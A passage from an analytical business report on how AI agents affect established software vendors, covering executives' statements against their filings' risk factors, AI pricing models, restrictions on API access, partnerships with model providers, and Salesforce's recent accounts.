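If Nadella is right, even systems of record are only safe for a while. But he also described Copilot as the "organizing layer" through which people would reach Microsoft's programs and agents, and Cloud Wars, a site that covers the cloud industry, thought his main aim was to present Microsoft as the company best able to lead the change. Microsoft sells business applications itself, but it had little to lose by the admission, because those applications bring in a small part of its revenue and it has agents and cloud computing to sell in their place. Workday has no comparable businesses to fall back on, and Bhusri said more mildly that AI gives the company "the chance to do it all again".

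### The same companies' risk factors

Figma held its call and filed its annual report on the same day. In the report, it warned of all four routes by which AI could take its revenue. Customers might need fewer designers and developers, and so fewer seats, "even if output increases". They might move work to products that turn a prompt directly into an application, build their own tools, or rely less on screens, which would make screen design less valuable. Figma added that customers could switch to rival platforms more easily as AI tools become able to convert files and recreate designs there.

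Other vendors show a similar contrast. The Adobe and HubSpot statements in the table come from Deep News' *Executives Downplay AI Agent Threats While Corporate Filings Reveal Contradictory Concerns*, and Microsoft's warning comes from Sutherland's *High-Tech Titans Diverge on AI Strategy as Competition Heats Up*.

| Firm | Chief executive's public position | Warning in a filing |
|---|---|---|
| Figma | February 2026: Figma improves as AI improves | February 2026: customers may buy fewer seats, and parts of the platform may become obsolete |
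| Workday | January 2026: AI is a tailwind | Quarter to July 2026: general-purpose agents may compete with Workday, and customers may renew for fewer staff |
| HubSpot | November 2025: HubSpot is well placed to lead in AI | February 2026: customers could build their own CRM tools with AI |
| Adobe | March 2026: Adobe's products suit a world full of agents | January 2026: competition from sellers of AI agents is increasing |
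| Microsoft | December 2024: agents will absorb business applications | Financial year 2024: "AI-first application companies" threaten its productivity software |

Laura Bratton of The Information counted 27 software firms that had described AI agents as a competitive risk in their filings by about mid-March 2026, up from seven in the same period of 2025.

The two columns don't strictly contradict each other. An executive who calls AI a tailwind is predicting the most likely outcome, while a risk factor describes something that could go wrong. Figma also warned of lower profit margins in both places. In its filing, it expected spending on AI to reduce margins in the short term. On the call, its finance chief, Praveer Melwani, forecast an operating margin of about 8 per cent for 2026, down from 12 per cent in 2025. Both figures leave out costs such as shares given to staff.

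### Why companies publish frightening warnings

US law gives companies a legal reason to warn investors about risks. If a chief executive predicts strong growth that doesn't come, and shareholders sue after the shares fall, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 lets a judge dismiss the claim before the company has to hand over internal documents, provided the prediction came with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. Warnings in a company's filings can protect an optimistic prediction made on an earnings call if the company tells listeners where to find them, which is why calls usually open with a disclaimer.

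The law firm Katten, in *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, cites a 2010 case against American Express in which a federal appeals court required warnings that were not boilerplate and "conveyed substantive information". So a company may add detail to its warnings because its managers are worried, or because its lawyers advise it to.

Listing risk factors in the annual report was voluntary until December 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, made it compulsory. Accounting researchers used the change to test whether warnings encourage optimism, comparing companies that had published risk factors all along with companies that started only because of the rule. Afterwards, the second group made more forward-looking statements in their annual reports than the first group, and more positive ones. The effect was stronger at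 companies that shareholders had sued before and at those based where federal judges were friendlier to shareholders, which suggests that legal protection was the reason.

The researchers also found that outsiders became better informed about the late starters, so some of the extra optimism had substance. A study in *The Accounting Review* had less favorable findings, suggesting that disclaimers do more to protect companies that mislead investors than to protect the investors.

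The rule also made it harder to tell from risk factors which companies were more likely to be sued. Before 2005, companies at greater risk of a lawsuit published more risk factors and revised them more from year to year. After the rule, low-risk companies caught up, according to *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014).

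Lawyers also advise companies to read their competitors' risk factors before drafting their own. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Workday said it must show that its products are better than generic language models and "vibe coding", in which people create software by describing it to an AI. HubSpot's February filing contains a nearly identical sentence, according to Deep News. Some of the rise from seven to 27 may therefore come from lawyers borrowing each other's wording rather than from more companies seeing a threat.

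The verb in a risk warning can be more informative than the topic. Figma wrote that AI developments "are already impacting the software industry significantly", but it used "may" when discussing its own seats. A company that describes a danger as hypothetical after it has materialised risks a lawsuit, although courts disagree about whether a warning implies anything about the present. A change from "may" to "have" in Figma's future filings would be significant.

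### How much of the disclosure is about competition

Three large studies have counted AI risks in company reports, and in each of them a substantial share concerns competition.

| Study | Reports examined | Share with AI risk | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | More than 30,000 US annual reports, 2020–2024 | 4% in 2020, 43% in 2024 | Second to legal risk in a sample of 50 |
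| Greaves | Filings by S&P 500 companies, to July 2025 | 380 companies added or expanded an AI risk within a year | 168 companies |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 UK annual reports, 2020 to early 2026 | 2.8% in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 | 27.4% of all 2025 reports, the largest category |

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched the filings of more than 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning". Over 75 per cent of software companies mentioned AI risks, the highest share of any large industry. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies: ten technology giants, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that had only just begun to mention AI as a risk. They report averages of eight sentences per filing on competition and 11 on legal matters. These averages presumably leave out companies that did not mention the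 risk in question, since 444 sentences across 50 filings is fewer than nine per filing.

"Competition" is also a loose label, and the two people who sorted the sentences agreed less often about it than about any other category. Many of the companies were worried about falling behind in AI or about the large investments needed to keep up. An airline that fears its rivals will use AI better has a competitive AI risk, but it isn't at risk of being replaced by AI. In *Their capital at risk*, Greaves (2025) found 168 companies that warned about competition, about 44 per cent of those with new or longer AI warnings. That count shows how common the worry is, but not how many companies fear replacement.

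The studies also show that most warnings contain little detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to grade each passage. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" counted as boilerplate, because any company could publish it. To count as substantive, a passage had to describe how the risk would work and include something concrete, such as a budget or a named system. In 2025, 643 of the 1,561 reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 67 did so substantively. Most of the others only named an area of concern.

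The language model's labels for the kind of risk a passage described often differed from a human reader's, so the 27.4 per cent figure is approximate. The overall rise is more reliable, and is almost as steep in Britain as in the United States. UK companies don't generally write their annual reports with the American Act in mind, so the Act can't be the only reason for the vague warnings. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that some boards may not yet know enough to be specific, and that others may fear legal claims or a bad reaction from investors.

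By this standard, Figma's warnings are unusually good. It named the mechanism (higher output from fewer designers) and the consequence (fewer seats), but gave no figures.

### False claims about AI products

Companies can also exaggerate how much AI they have. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, repeatedly warned them against "AI washing", or making misleading claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle the SEC's charges that they had lied about using AI. In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the great majority of orders.

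The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, has also pursued software sellers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines.

None of these companies was a large established vendor, but that is little evidence that large vendors are more honest. Regulators won these cases because the claims were about present facts that investigators could check, such as how many orders needed a human. Vague optimism such as "AI is a tailwind" can't be checked this way, and US courts usually dismiss complaints about it as puffery. As a result, the safest statements for executives often give investors the least information.

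Companies can also publish accurate figures that reveal little. Workday reported 1.7 billion "AI actions" on its platform in its financial year to January 2026, an average of about 400 a day for each of its 11,500 customers. That count doesn't show what customers paid for those actions or whether they would miss them. Salesforce has similar freedom to choose which AI figures it publishes.

### Who gains from predictions of collapse

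People who predict the end of established software firms also have interests. Short sellers profit if a gloomy forecast pushes a share price down, whether or not it comes true. Consultants can sell advice on surviving, and AlixPartners is known for rescuing companies in trouble. Its *We graded 500+ enterprise software companies against AI disruption* warned that 24 per cent of them, or at least 120 companies, "may not survive". AlixPartners also described coding a tool for a client that cancelled its subscription to the leading product the next day, but it named neither the client nor the product. The companies it graded are privately owned, so it may know things about them that the stock market doesn't. Even so, its warning can't be proved wrong, because it says only "may" and gives no date.

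Start-up investors want buyers and other investors to believe that established vendors are vulnerable. The investment firm Activant Capital wrote that disruption of pricing was moving "from risk to reality". But in the same essay it noted that job postings for software engineers had kept rising in 2025 despite coding agents, which counts against the idea that those agents will soon replace developers. The essay is more credible because it includes evidence against the firm's own case.

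Model providers have mixed motives, because software vendors are both their rivals and their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which creates designs and prototypes. Weeks earlier it had asked Figma and Canva, both longtime customers, to be partners in the launch announcement, according to The Information (2026). Anthropic wants its products to look powerful, but it doesn't want to frighten companies that pay for its models, so its statements could overstate or understate the threat. In January it had played down the plugins that alarmed investors. Figma had warned in February about rivals that go directly from prompt to product, and within two months Anthropic, one of its suppliers, was offering something very close to that.

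### Which statements to believe

A statement is informative if troubled and healthy firms would make it at very different rates. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is already hurting a vendor. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| The vendor's statement | Chance of hearing it if AI is hurting the vendor | Chance if it is not | Chance that AI is hurting the vendor, after hearing it |
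|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tailwind | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| AI may increase competition | 80% | 75% | 52% |
| 97% of revenue from existing customers retained | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| AI is costing us sales | 30% | 1% | 97% |

An investor learns almost nothing from the first two statements, because nearly every vendor makes them. An urgent memo to staff is similarly uninformative, as Gates's and Elop's memos suggest. Dan Rosensweig's admission in May 2023 that ChatGPT was slowing Chegg's sign-ups belongs in the last row. It was specific, and Chegg's shares plunged, so a chief executive with a healthy business would have had no reason to make it.

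Figma made statements of the third kind. It reported keeping 97 per cent of the revenue from existing customers, before counting any increases in their spending. With those increases included, the same customers were paying 136 per cent of what they had paid a year earlier. The company also forecast 2026 revenue of $1.366 billion to $1.374 billion, about 30 per cent more than in 2025. Investors can check that forecast within a year, and missing a forecast usually hurts a company's share price and its managers' reputations.

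Both retention rates cover only customers that spend more than $10,000 a year, so they leave out the small customers who could most easily switch to a general assistant. A change in Figma's prices and packages added several percentage points to its revenue growth in 2025, so some of the higher spending came from higher prices. Retention also leaves out potential customers who never signed up, and Chegg's trouble began with them. However, Figma reported a net gain of 951 customers above the $10,000 threshold in the last quarter of 2025.

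## Changes in prices, data access and partnerships

What software vendors change is better evidence of their worries about AI than what their chief executives say in interviews, because a change such as a new price list puts revenue at risk. Since 2023, many have begun charging for AI by the task as well as by the seat, partly to make up for seats that customers may no longer need. Some now limit the access that other companies' AI agents have to records stored in the vendors' products, or charge for it. Many have also made deals with model providers that compete with them.

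### Four ways to charge

| Method | What the customer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Each user, however much they use the program | Microsoft 365 plans with its AI assistant Copilot included, $18 to $32 a month |
| Usage | Each unit consumed, usually billed afterwards | The model provider Cohere bills by the token, a short piece of text |
| Credits | A balance or allowance that each action reduces | Workday's Flex Credits |
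| Outcomes | Each completed result | Fin, a customer service agent, at 99 cents per resolved query |

Workday has traditionally charged according to how many people a customer employs, so a customer that cuts its staff eventually pays less. Workday now argues that headcount no longer measures the value of its software, because one employee with AI agents will get far more done. It has kept its subscriptions but also sells yearly credits for its agents. According to Workday, looking something up uses 1 credit and completing a task uses 5. Redress Compliance (2026), which advises software buyers, found one recruiting task that uses 750, but no published price per credit. Buyers can therefore compare the costs of Workday's agents with each other, but not with the costs of a rival's agents.

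Credits also let a vendor raise prices without changing the price list. Suppose a $20 plan includes 1,000 credits and an AI-written report uses 10, so each report costs 20 cents. If the vendor raises the rate to 20 credits per report, each report costs 40 cents, but the plan still costs $20. If the vendor's model costs fall, it can keep the savings by leaving the credit rates unchanged.

Customers who are used to a fixed bill may dislike paying for usage. The coding tool Cursor introduced usage-based prices on 16 June 2025 and had to publish a clarification two weeks later. Workday tries to avoid surprises by warning customers when they have used 80, 90 and 100 per cent of their credits, and says it will negotiate with those who go over instead of cutting them off.

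### What 75 price lists show

The most systematic account of these changes is *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, by Pratik Gupta, who works at the payments company Stripe but did the research independently. In mid-September 2026, Gupta used public price pages and documentation to classify 75 AI offerings. Fifty-two came from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI firms. Another 14 were cloud platforms, and Gupta chose the other nine for their unusual pricing.

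Of the 52 offerings from AI firms, 23 had no public price. Sixteen of the other 29 were sold as flat subscriptions with a usage limit, and only one charged a plain fee per seat.

Gupta also traced public price changes at ten established vendors: Adobe, Canva, Duolingo, GitHub, HubSpot, Intercom, Microsoft, Notion, Salesforce and Zendesk. They typically added AI to an existing subscription as a paid extra or in a more expensive plan, then charged by usage where computing costs were high. Only Notion, which makes software for notes and projects, moved an AI product from a flat fee to credits. In July 2023 Microsoft announced Copilot as a $30-a-month addition to an office subscription, but by September 2026 it was selling whole plans with Copilot built in for about that price or less. The two versions may not have the same features, but including the assistant gives customers less reason to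 pay another company for one.

In Gupta's sample, only Sierra, Fin, Salesforce's Agentforce and Zendesk used outcome pricing, and all four sell customer service agents. Vendor and buyer can usually check whether an agent has dealt with a query, and the vendor can show that its agent did the work. It is harder to tell whether an AI assistant closed a sale or improved a design.

The sample probably misses some outcome pricing, because firms with no public price often sell through negotiation. Gupta cites a survey of 148 start-up founders in which 24 per cent mentioned outcome pricing, and an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found it at about one in ten of some 200 business software companies. The categories are also debatable. A second person independently classified some of the offerings and agreed with Gupta on eight of the 11 with public prices. The disagreements were all about products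 that mix several pricing methods.

Gupta also made four predictions and specified what would prove each one wrong:

- Most established vendors will keep a subscription and charge for AI use on top. This fails if more than two of the ten switch entirely to charging for consumption within two years.
- Credits will spread. This fails if two or more of Adobe, HubSpot, Salesforce and Notion abandon them for prices in dollars within two years.
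- Outcome pricing will grow only where both sides can verify the result. This fails if three or more companies publish outcome prices in a field where they can't, within two to three years.
- Seats will remain an important part of pricing. This fails if more than two of the ten publicly stop charging by the seat for AI products within two years.

Zendesk's removal of seat limits from its new AI plans in November 2026 may already be a counterexample to the last prediction. Even if the prediction holds, seat revenue could still fall sharply, because a help-desk vendor could list the same price per seat in 2028 as in 2026 but sell half as many seats. Price lists also don't measure demand, so Gupta's study can't show whether any of these methods keeps customers.

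### What it takes to replace 300 seats

Suppose a help-desk vendor has a customer that pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 seats. The customer starts using the vendor's AI agent and gives up 300 seats. For each conversation the agent handles, the vendor charges $2 and pays a model provider 50 cents.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue from 1,000 seats | $1,200,000 |
| Loss of 300 seats | −$360,000 |
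| 180,000 automated conversations at $2 | +$360,000 |
| Model costs at 50 cents each | −$90,000 |
| Net change for the vendor | −$90,000 |

At 180,000 conversations, the vendor has recovered its revenue, but its profit is still $90,000 lower. It needs 240,000 conversations to recover its profit, ignoring the small saving from serving fewer users.

That is only 800 conversations a year for each seat the customer gave up. If each support worker answers 20 queries a day, 225 days a year, the 300 workers would have answered 1.35 million. If the agent takes over all of those at $2 each, the vendor earns about $2 million after model costs, several times what it lost. So a customer service vendor could gain by helping its customers cut staff.

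The vendor gains only if competitors don't push the price below about 77 cents per conversation, its break-even point with 1.35 million conversations and model costs of 50 cents each. The calculation also assumes the customer buys the agent from its existing vendor. If it buys from Sierra instead, the existing vendor loses $360,000 and gains nothing.

Outcome pricing would be harder in departments that produce fewer, larger pieces of work. A designer's seat at the same price brings in $1,200 a year. If the designer finishes 200 pieces a year and an agent replaces them, the vendor must earn $6 on each piece after model costs to match that revenue, and persuade the customer that each piece is finished.

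### Intercom undercuts its own seats

Intercom, which sold help-desk software by the seat, launched its support bot Fin in March 2023. Later that year, in the interview *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, Asplund asked whether shrinking support teams would hurt the company. McCabe, the chief executive, said Intercom might need to "cannibalize a little bit of our seat business" but expected no severe damage, partly because people ask more questions when a bot answers well.

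Intercom at first charged $1.90 for each query that Fin resolved. McCabe said some customers thought this very cheap, because a human answer cost them $10 to $15, while others objected to paying nearly $2 every time software did its job. Intercom soon cut the price to 99 cents. Its seats cost $29, $85 or $132 a month, according to Fini, a competitor. At 99 cents, Fin has to resolve about 86 queries a month to bring in as much as one $85 seat.

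Those queries were much less profitable than seats, at least at first. McCabe said in 2023 that Intercom was selling Fin roughly at cost, hoping that models would become cheaper. A speaker quoted in Metacast's *Why Intercom Destroyed Its Predictable SaaS Revenue* called the switch "trading a good business for a worse business". Another said that Intercom had already gone five quarters without growth in new recurring revenue. If so, it had less to lose than a vendor whose seat sales were still rising, so Arrow's replacement effect would have been weak.

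Sacra's *Intercom at $343M/year* estimates that Intercom's growth slowed to 10 per cent in 2023, when customers with shrinking support teams gave up seats, and later recovered. Fin was new that year, so it is very unlikely to have caused most of those cuts, but they show how quickly a per-seat vendor suffers when its customers employ fewer people. Intercom kept charging for seats and added AI features to them to encourage customers to buy more expensive plans. Indie Hackers' *Des Traynor on building and growing Intercom to $400M ARR* put Fin at nearly $100 million of Intercom's $400 million in annual recurring revenue, so about three-quarters still came from other products.

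By April 2026, Intercom was describing its decision more boldly. Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) says that the company "chose to cannibalize" its seat-based software. The podcast GTMnow reported that Intercom promised some customers up to $1 million if Fin missed its targets, and that Fin was resolving a million queries a week and bringing in over $100 million a year. At 99 cents per query, that volume would bring in only about $51 million a year. The query and revenue figures may come from different dates, or customers may have been paying for more than resolved queries.

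Fin's resolution rate needs similar caution. Salesforce gives an average of 76 per cent, but McCabe explained in 2023 that Intercom is paid when "we believe" Fin has fixed the problem and the query didn't need a human. Intercom therefore had a financial interest in counting queries as resolved, and it could mistake a person who gave up in frustration for one who got an answer. But a business that kept receiving complaints would probably notice the overcounting.

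Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company, by then renamed Fin, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce (2026)). That is roughly nine times its yearly revenue of $400 million, so this was not a distressed sale. The purchase closed on 10 September, and Fin will keep serving its more than 30,000 existing customers (Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*).

Intercom is the best evidence that an established vendor can survive selling an AI agent that competes with its own per-seat subscriptions. It is weaker evidence that doing so keeps customers, because none of these accounts gives a renewal rate for those who adopted Fin, its AI agent. Intercom is also only one firm, and it operates in the only field where Gupta found outcome pricing.

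### Who can read the customer's records

A vendor can also try to protect its position by controlling access to the data it stores. Other programs read and change that data through a set of commands called an application programming interface (API). Vendors used to welcome this because each connection made their product more useful. AI agents have changed that, since an agent that reads a CRM program through its API can do a salesperson's work without the customer paying for a seat.

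Slack, Salesforce's messaging service, changed its API terms on 29 May 2025. The new terms barred other companies' programs from indexing, copying or storing Slack data long term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Glean, which sells a search tool for companies' internal information, objected that customers could no longer add their Slack messages to its index (The Star's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports* (2025)).

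On the same day, Slack (2025) announced an alternative, a live search service. With its own copy of the messages, Glean could analyse years of them alongside other documents and rank the results as it liked. With live search, an outside program has to send Slack a question each time and can use only what Slack returns. Slack opened the service to AI agents that October, as The Letter Two's *Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents* (2025) reported. According to Slack's *Real-time Search API*, only programs in Slack's public directory and those that customers build for themselves can use it.

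The German software company SAP went further in April 2026. Its new policy stops outside AI agents from using its APIs to "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" except through systems SAP has approved, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026). SAP's own assistant, Joule, is allowed. Partners that had already built connections to SAP for Microsoft Copilot and a Salesforce assistant protested, and SAP's German-speaking user group asked for clarification (DSAG's *New SAP API Policy* (2026)).

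Other vendors charge for access or cap it. In May 2026 ServiceNow introduced Action Fabric, a layer that outside agents must go through, and bills customers for each action an agent completes there. Datadog, which monitors companies' computer systems, limits customers to 5,000 agent requests a day or 50,000 a month, with exceptions. According to Redress Compliance, Workday includes between 2.5 million and 6.5 million API requests a year, depending on the customer's size, then charges 60 credits for every 10,000 more. An extra million requests would use 6,000 credits, as many as 1,200 completed tasks at 5 credits each. The smallest allowance is about 6,800 requests a day, and PYMNTS notes that a single agent can make thousands.

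### Safety, cost and tolls

Vendors say these rules protect security and performance. Slack's live search returns only what the person asking is allowed to see, whereas a copy stored by another company might still contain messages from a channel that person can no longer access. That is a reasonable argument for Slack's ban on copying, although some customers might accept the risk for better search. SAP's chief executive said the company had to slow access down when "millions of calls" arrived at once (ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*).

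A cap or a speed limit would be enough to protect performance, and neither security nor performance explains why SAP's own assistant gets easier access than an outside one. Charges per action are easier to explain as a way to replace lost revenue. Workday's Aneel Bhusri said charging for agent access had considerable financial upside, according to PYMNTS. A JPMorgan analyst described ServiceNow's charge as effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with data they already keep in ServiceNow.

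If another company's agent now answered the 1.35 million queries from the customer that gave up 300 seats, the help-desk vendor could recover its $360,000 by charging about 27 cents for each query the agent looks up. The vendor would pay no model costs, so charging for access could be a safer business than running its own agent. But the customer would pay as much as it did for the seats it gave up, mostly for permission to use its own records.

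Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged chief information officers to push back. Forrester sells advice to these executives, but its objection applies to tolls generally, because customers who think a vendor is charging them unfairly for access to their own data have a reason to move it. A high enough toll could justify keeping a second copy of the records elsewhere, and agents would make that copy easier to maintain.

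Klein and Wieczorek argue that customers as a whole would lose the advantage of shared protocols if these turned into proprietary gatekeepers. Connecting 20 programs directly to one another means maintaining 190 connections, while a shared protocol needs only 20. Requiring an agent to follow SAP's rules for one record and pay ServiceNow's fee for the next is a step towards such gatekeeping.

There is little evidence yet on whether limits keep customers. PYMNTS wrote in May that no one had tested either tolls or restrictions on large buyers at scale. Redress Compliance reports that Workday won't charge for requests above the allowance until 31 January 2027, and Workday states that it charges only customers who have signed its new credit policy. Renewal rates could also mislead, because they don't distinguish customers that like the product from those that stay because their data is hard to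 extract.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Partnerships with model providers take two main forms. In one, the vendor builds a connector so that people can use its program from inside an assistant such as Claude. The Anthropic connectors that briefly lifted software shares in February 2026 were of this kind, as is the one that came with Action Fabric, which lets Claude Cowork work directly in ServiceNow. The customer pays ServiceNow for each action and Anthropic for the model, so both companies gain from heavier use. But employees work in Claude, so ServiceNow loses some of its contact with the people who use its records.

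In the other form, the vendor rents a model to put inside its own product. Intercom built the first version of Fin on OpenAI's GPT-4. Thomson Reuters adapted OpenAI's models for its legal assistant, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Adapting a model this way, called fine-tuning, means training it further on data that the company prepares and uploads to the provider's computers. The company pays for the training and again whenever anyone uses the adapted model.

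A software vendor that relies on an AI provider can lose features as well as favorable prices. SAP (2024) warned customers in its contract terms that it might withdraw an AI feature if an outside supplier discontinued it or changed its terms. The provider can also start selling a competing product, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Design while Figma was a customer.

Qian and colleagues modelled a single provider that supplies two competing application firms. As computing gets cheaper, the provider earns more and consumers benefit, but the application firms may earn less. One likely reason is that cheaper fine-tuning lets both firms improve their products, so they spend more on quality without gaining an advantage over each other. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always raise the provider's profits and lower the application firms'. The model is purely theoretical, and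 its provider sells no applications. A real provider that sells them would have another way to take the application firms' profits, though it might also treat those firms more carefully if it earned a lot from supplying them.

Vendors can reduce this dependence by keeping the ability to switch models. In 2023 Des Traynor, Intercom's other co-founder, wanted the company to avoid being "so heavily coupled" to one model that it could never try another, and McCabe thought the company might eventually run its own. By 2026 Fin was running on Apex, a proprietary model for customer support. Salesforce says Apex resolves more queries than the leading general models, though newer ones have come out since that announcement in June. Fin's narrow job probably made Apex easier to develop, because a company can check a support model against millions of past queries. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate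 that building a model on the scale of GPT-4 from scratch would cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing model needs far less computing.

Customers are using these partnerships, but there is less evidence that the partnerships stop them from leaving. More than 5,500 customers use at least one of Workday's agents, 35 per cent more than in the previous quarter, but Workday doesn't say whether they renew more often than others or buy fewer seats. ServiceNow could provide a more useful figure because it bills for each action in Action Fabric. It will therefore know how much of each customer's work comes through Claude and other outside agents, and whether the customers that use those agents most are the ones giving up seats.

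## Salesforce and Adobe: what their accounts show

Salesforce and Adobe have both put AI into their main products and changed how they charge for it. Their revenue rose throughout 2026, but by about the start of December each company's shares had fallen some 30 per cent in the year. Company accounts are the best public evidence of whether customers are leaving, but they are published after a delay. Salesforce's latest cover the quarter to 31 October 2026, and Adobe's run to the end of August. The companies also choose which AI figures to publish, and can redefine them.

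### Agentforce and its prices

Salesforce began selling Agentforce in October 2024. Customers use it to build agents that answer support queries, follow up sales leads or update records. At first it cost $2 per conversation. In May 2025 Salesforce added credit-based pricing at 10 cents per agent action, so a conversation that needs six actions costs 60 cents. Per-user licences and company-wide agreements followed. By late 2026 Salesforce was increasingly including agents in the licences customers already buy, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026).

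Each change made Agentforce easier to buy and its revenue harder to measure. A $2 fee per conversation is clearly AI revenue, but when the agent is included in a per-user subscription, Salesforce has to decide how much of the price to attribute to it.

Salesforce was also one of Agentforce's largest users. Around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Asked on that month's results call why other software firms had not done the same, management answered that Salesforce had gone first and was shifting support staff into sales, according to StatementDog's *賽富時 (CRM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

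The cut was good publicity for Agentforce, but it also suggested that vendors could sell fewer help-desk seats. If an outside customer paying $100 a month per seat made the same cut, it would pay its vendor $4.8 million less a year.

### Growth without the purchases

Salesforce's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $11.63 billion, up 13 per cent from $10.26 billion a year earlier. Informatica, which Salesforce did not yet own in the earlier quarter, contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by just under 9 per cent.

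Salesforce bought other companies besides Informatica. It completed its takeover of Fin on 10 September, and in August it had expected Fin and Contentful, which makes software for managing website content, to add $200 million by the end of January. If about a third of that arrived before 31 October, the businesses Salesforce already owned grew by about 8 per cent.

| Quarter | Reported growth | Growth without purchases |
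|---|---|---|
| To October 2025 | 9% | 9% |
| To July 2026 | 11% | about 6% |
| To October 2026 | 13% | about 8% |

Robin Washington, the finance chief, promised in August that growth excluding acquisitions would speed up in the second half of the year. It did, but only to slightly below the rate of a year earlier.

Investors were more interested in the forecasts. Salesforce's shares jumped about 13 per cent after the August results, according to INDmoney, when underlying growth was 6 per cent. They fell more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading on 2 December, when underlying growth was 8 per cent. The company forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the quarter to January, and the midpoint was only 1 per cent below what analysts expected.

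That forecast implies growth of 8 to 10 per cent, down from 13. Much of the slowdown is because Salesforce owned Informatica for most of the quarter to January 2026, so the acquisition now counts in both periods being compared.

The same applies to current remaining performance obligations (cRPO), the contracted revenue that Salesforce expects to record within 12 months. It grew 14 per cent in the year to October, and Salesforce expects 9 per cent in the year to January. A year earlier, Salesforce had forecast growth of about 11 per cent without Informatica and 15 per cent with it, according to Alpha Spread, so the purchase added about four points. Analysts knew this and still expected 11 per cent, Wheatley reports, so the disappointment was the two-point shortfall.

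Salesforce's earnings per share rose 13 per cent although its net income fell 2.5 per cent, because the profit was divided among fewer shares. The company had spent $25 billion buying back its own shares, which reduced their number by 14 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). Its operating margin improved from 21.3 to 22.8 per cent, but free cash flow fell by a third to $1.5 billion.

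In the same quarter, Salesforce agreed to buy Braze, a marketing software firm, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. Measuring how its older business of selling software per seat is doing will get harder in 2027, because it will mean subtracting the revenue from these acquisitions too.

### Seven billion tasks

Salesforce has given investors a series of different measures of its AI business. Several of them use annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. Salesforce's Data 360 product gathers a customer's records in one place for AI agents to use.

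| Quarter to | AI figures Salesforce published |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 6,000 paid Agentforce deals |
| October 2025 | 9,500 paid deals; 3.2 trillion tokens; Agentforce ARR of $540 million, or $1.4 billion with Data 360 |
| April 2026 | Agentforce ARR of about $1.2 billion, or nearly $3.4 billion with Data 360 |
| July 2026 | Agentforce ARR above $1.5 billion, or nearly $3.9 billion with Data 360; 3.2 billion tasks |
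| October 2026 | 7.2 billion tasks; no ARR for Agentforce |

Agentforce ARR rose from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion in Salesforce's July 2026 figures, but the rise is less impressive than it looks. Salesforce widened the definition that quarter to include its other AI offerings, Slackbot (an assistant inside Slack) and Headless 360, which lets outside agents work with Salesforce without using its screens. The release did not separate the effect of the new definition, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise was growth.

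Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) notes that the combined figure of $3.9 billion for Agentforce and the data products, "up over 210%", includes Informatica's cloud products. Agentforce accounts for about $1.1 billion of the $2.6 billion increase over the year, and the data products account for the other $1.5 billion or so. Informatica could explain much of the data products' increase, since its revenue was running at $1.8 billion a year, although only part of that is cloud subscriptions.

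Salesforce has changed how it counts AI tasks, which it calls Agentic Work Units. In August it reported 3.2 billion for the quarter. In December it raised that figure to 4 billion, on what EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) called a restated basis, and compared it with 7.2 billion for the following quarter. The restatement didn't inflate growth, since it lowered the rate from 125 per cent to 80. But the change in counting added 800 million tasks, which suggests that the unit is loosely defined.

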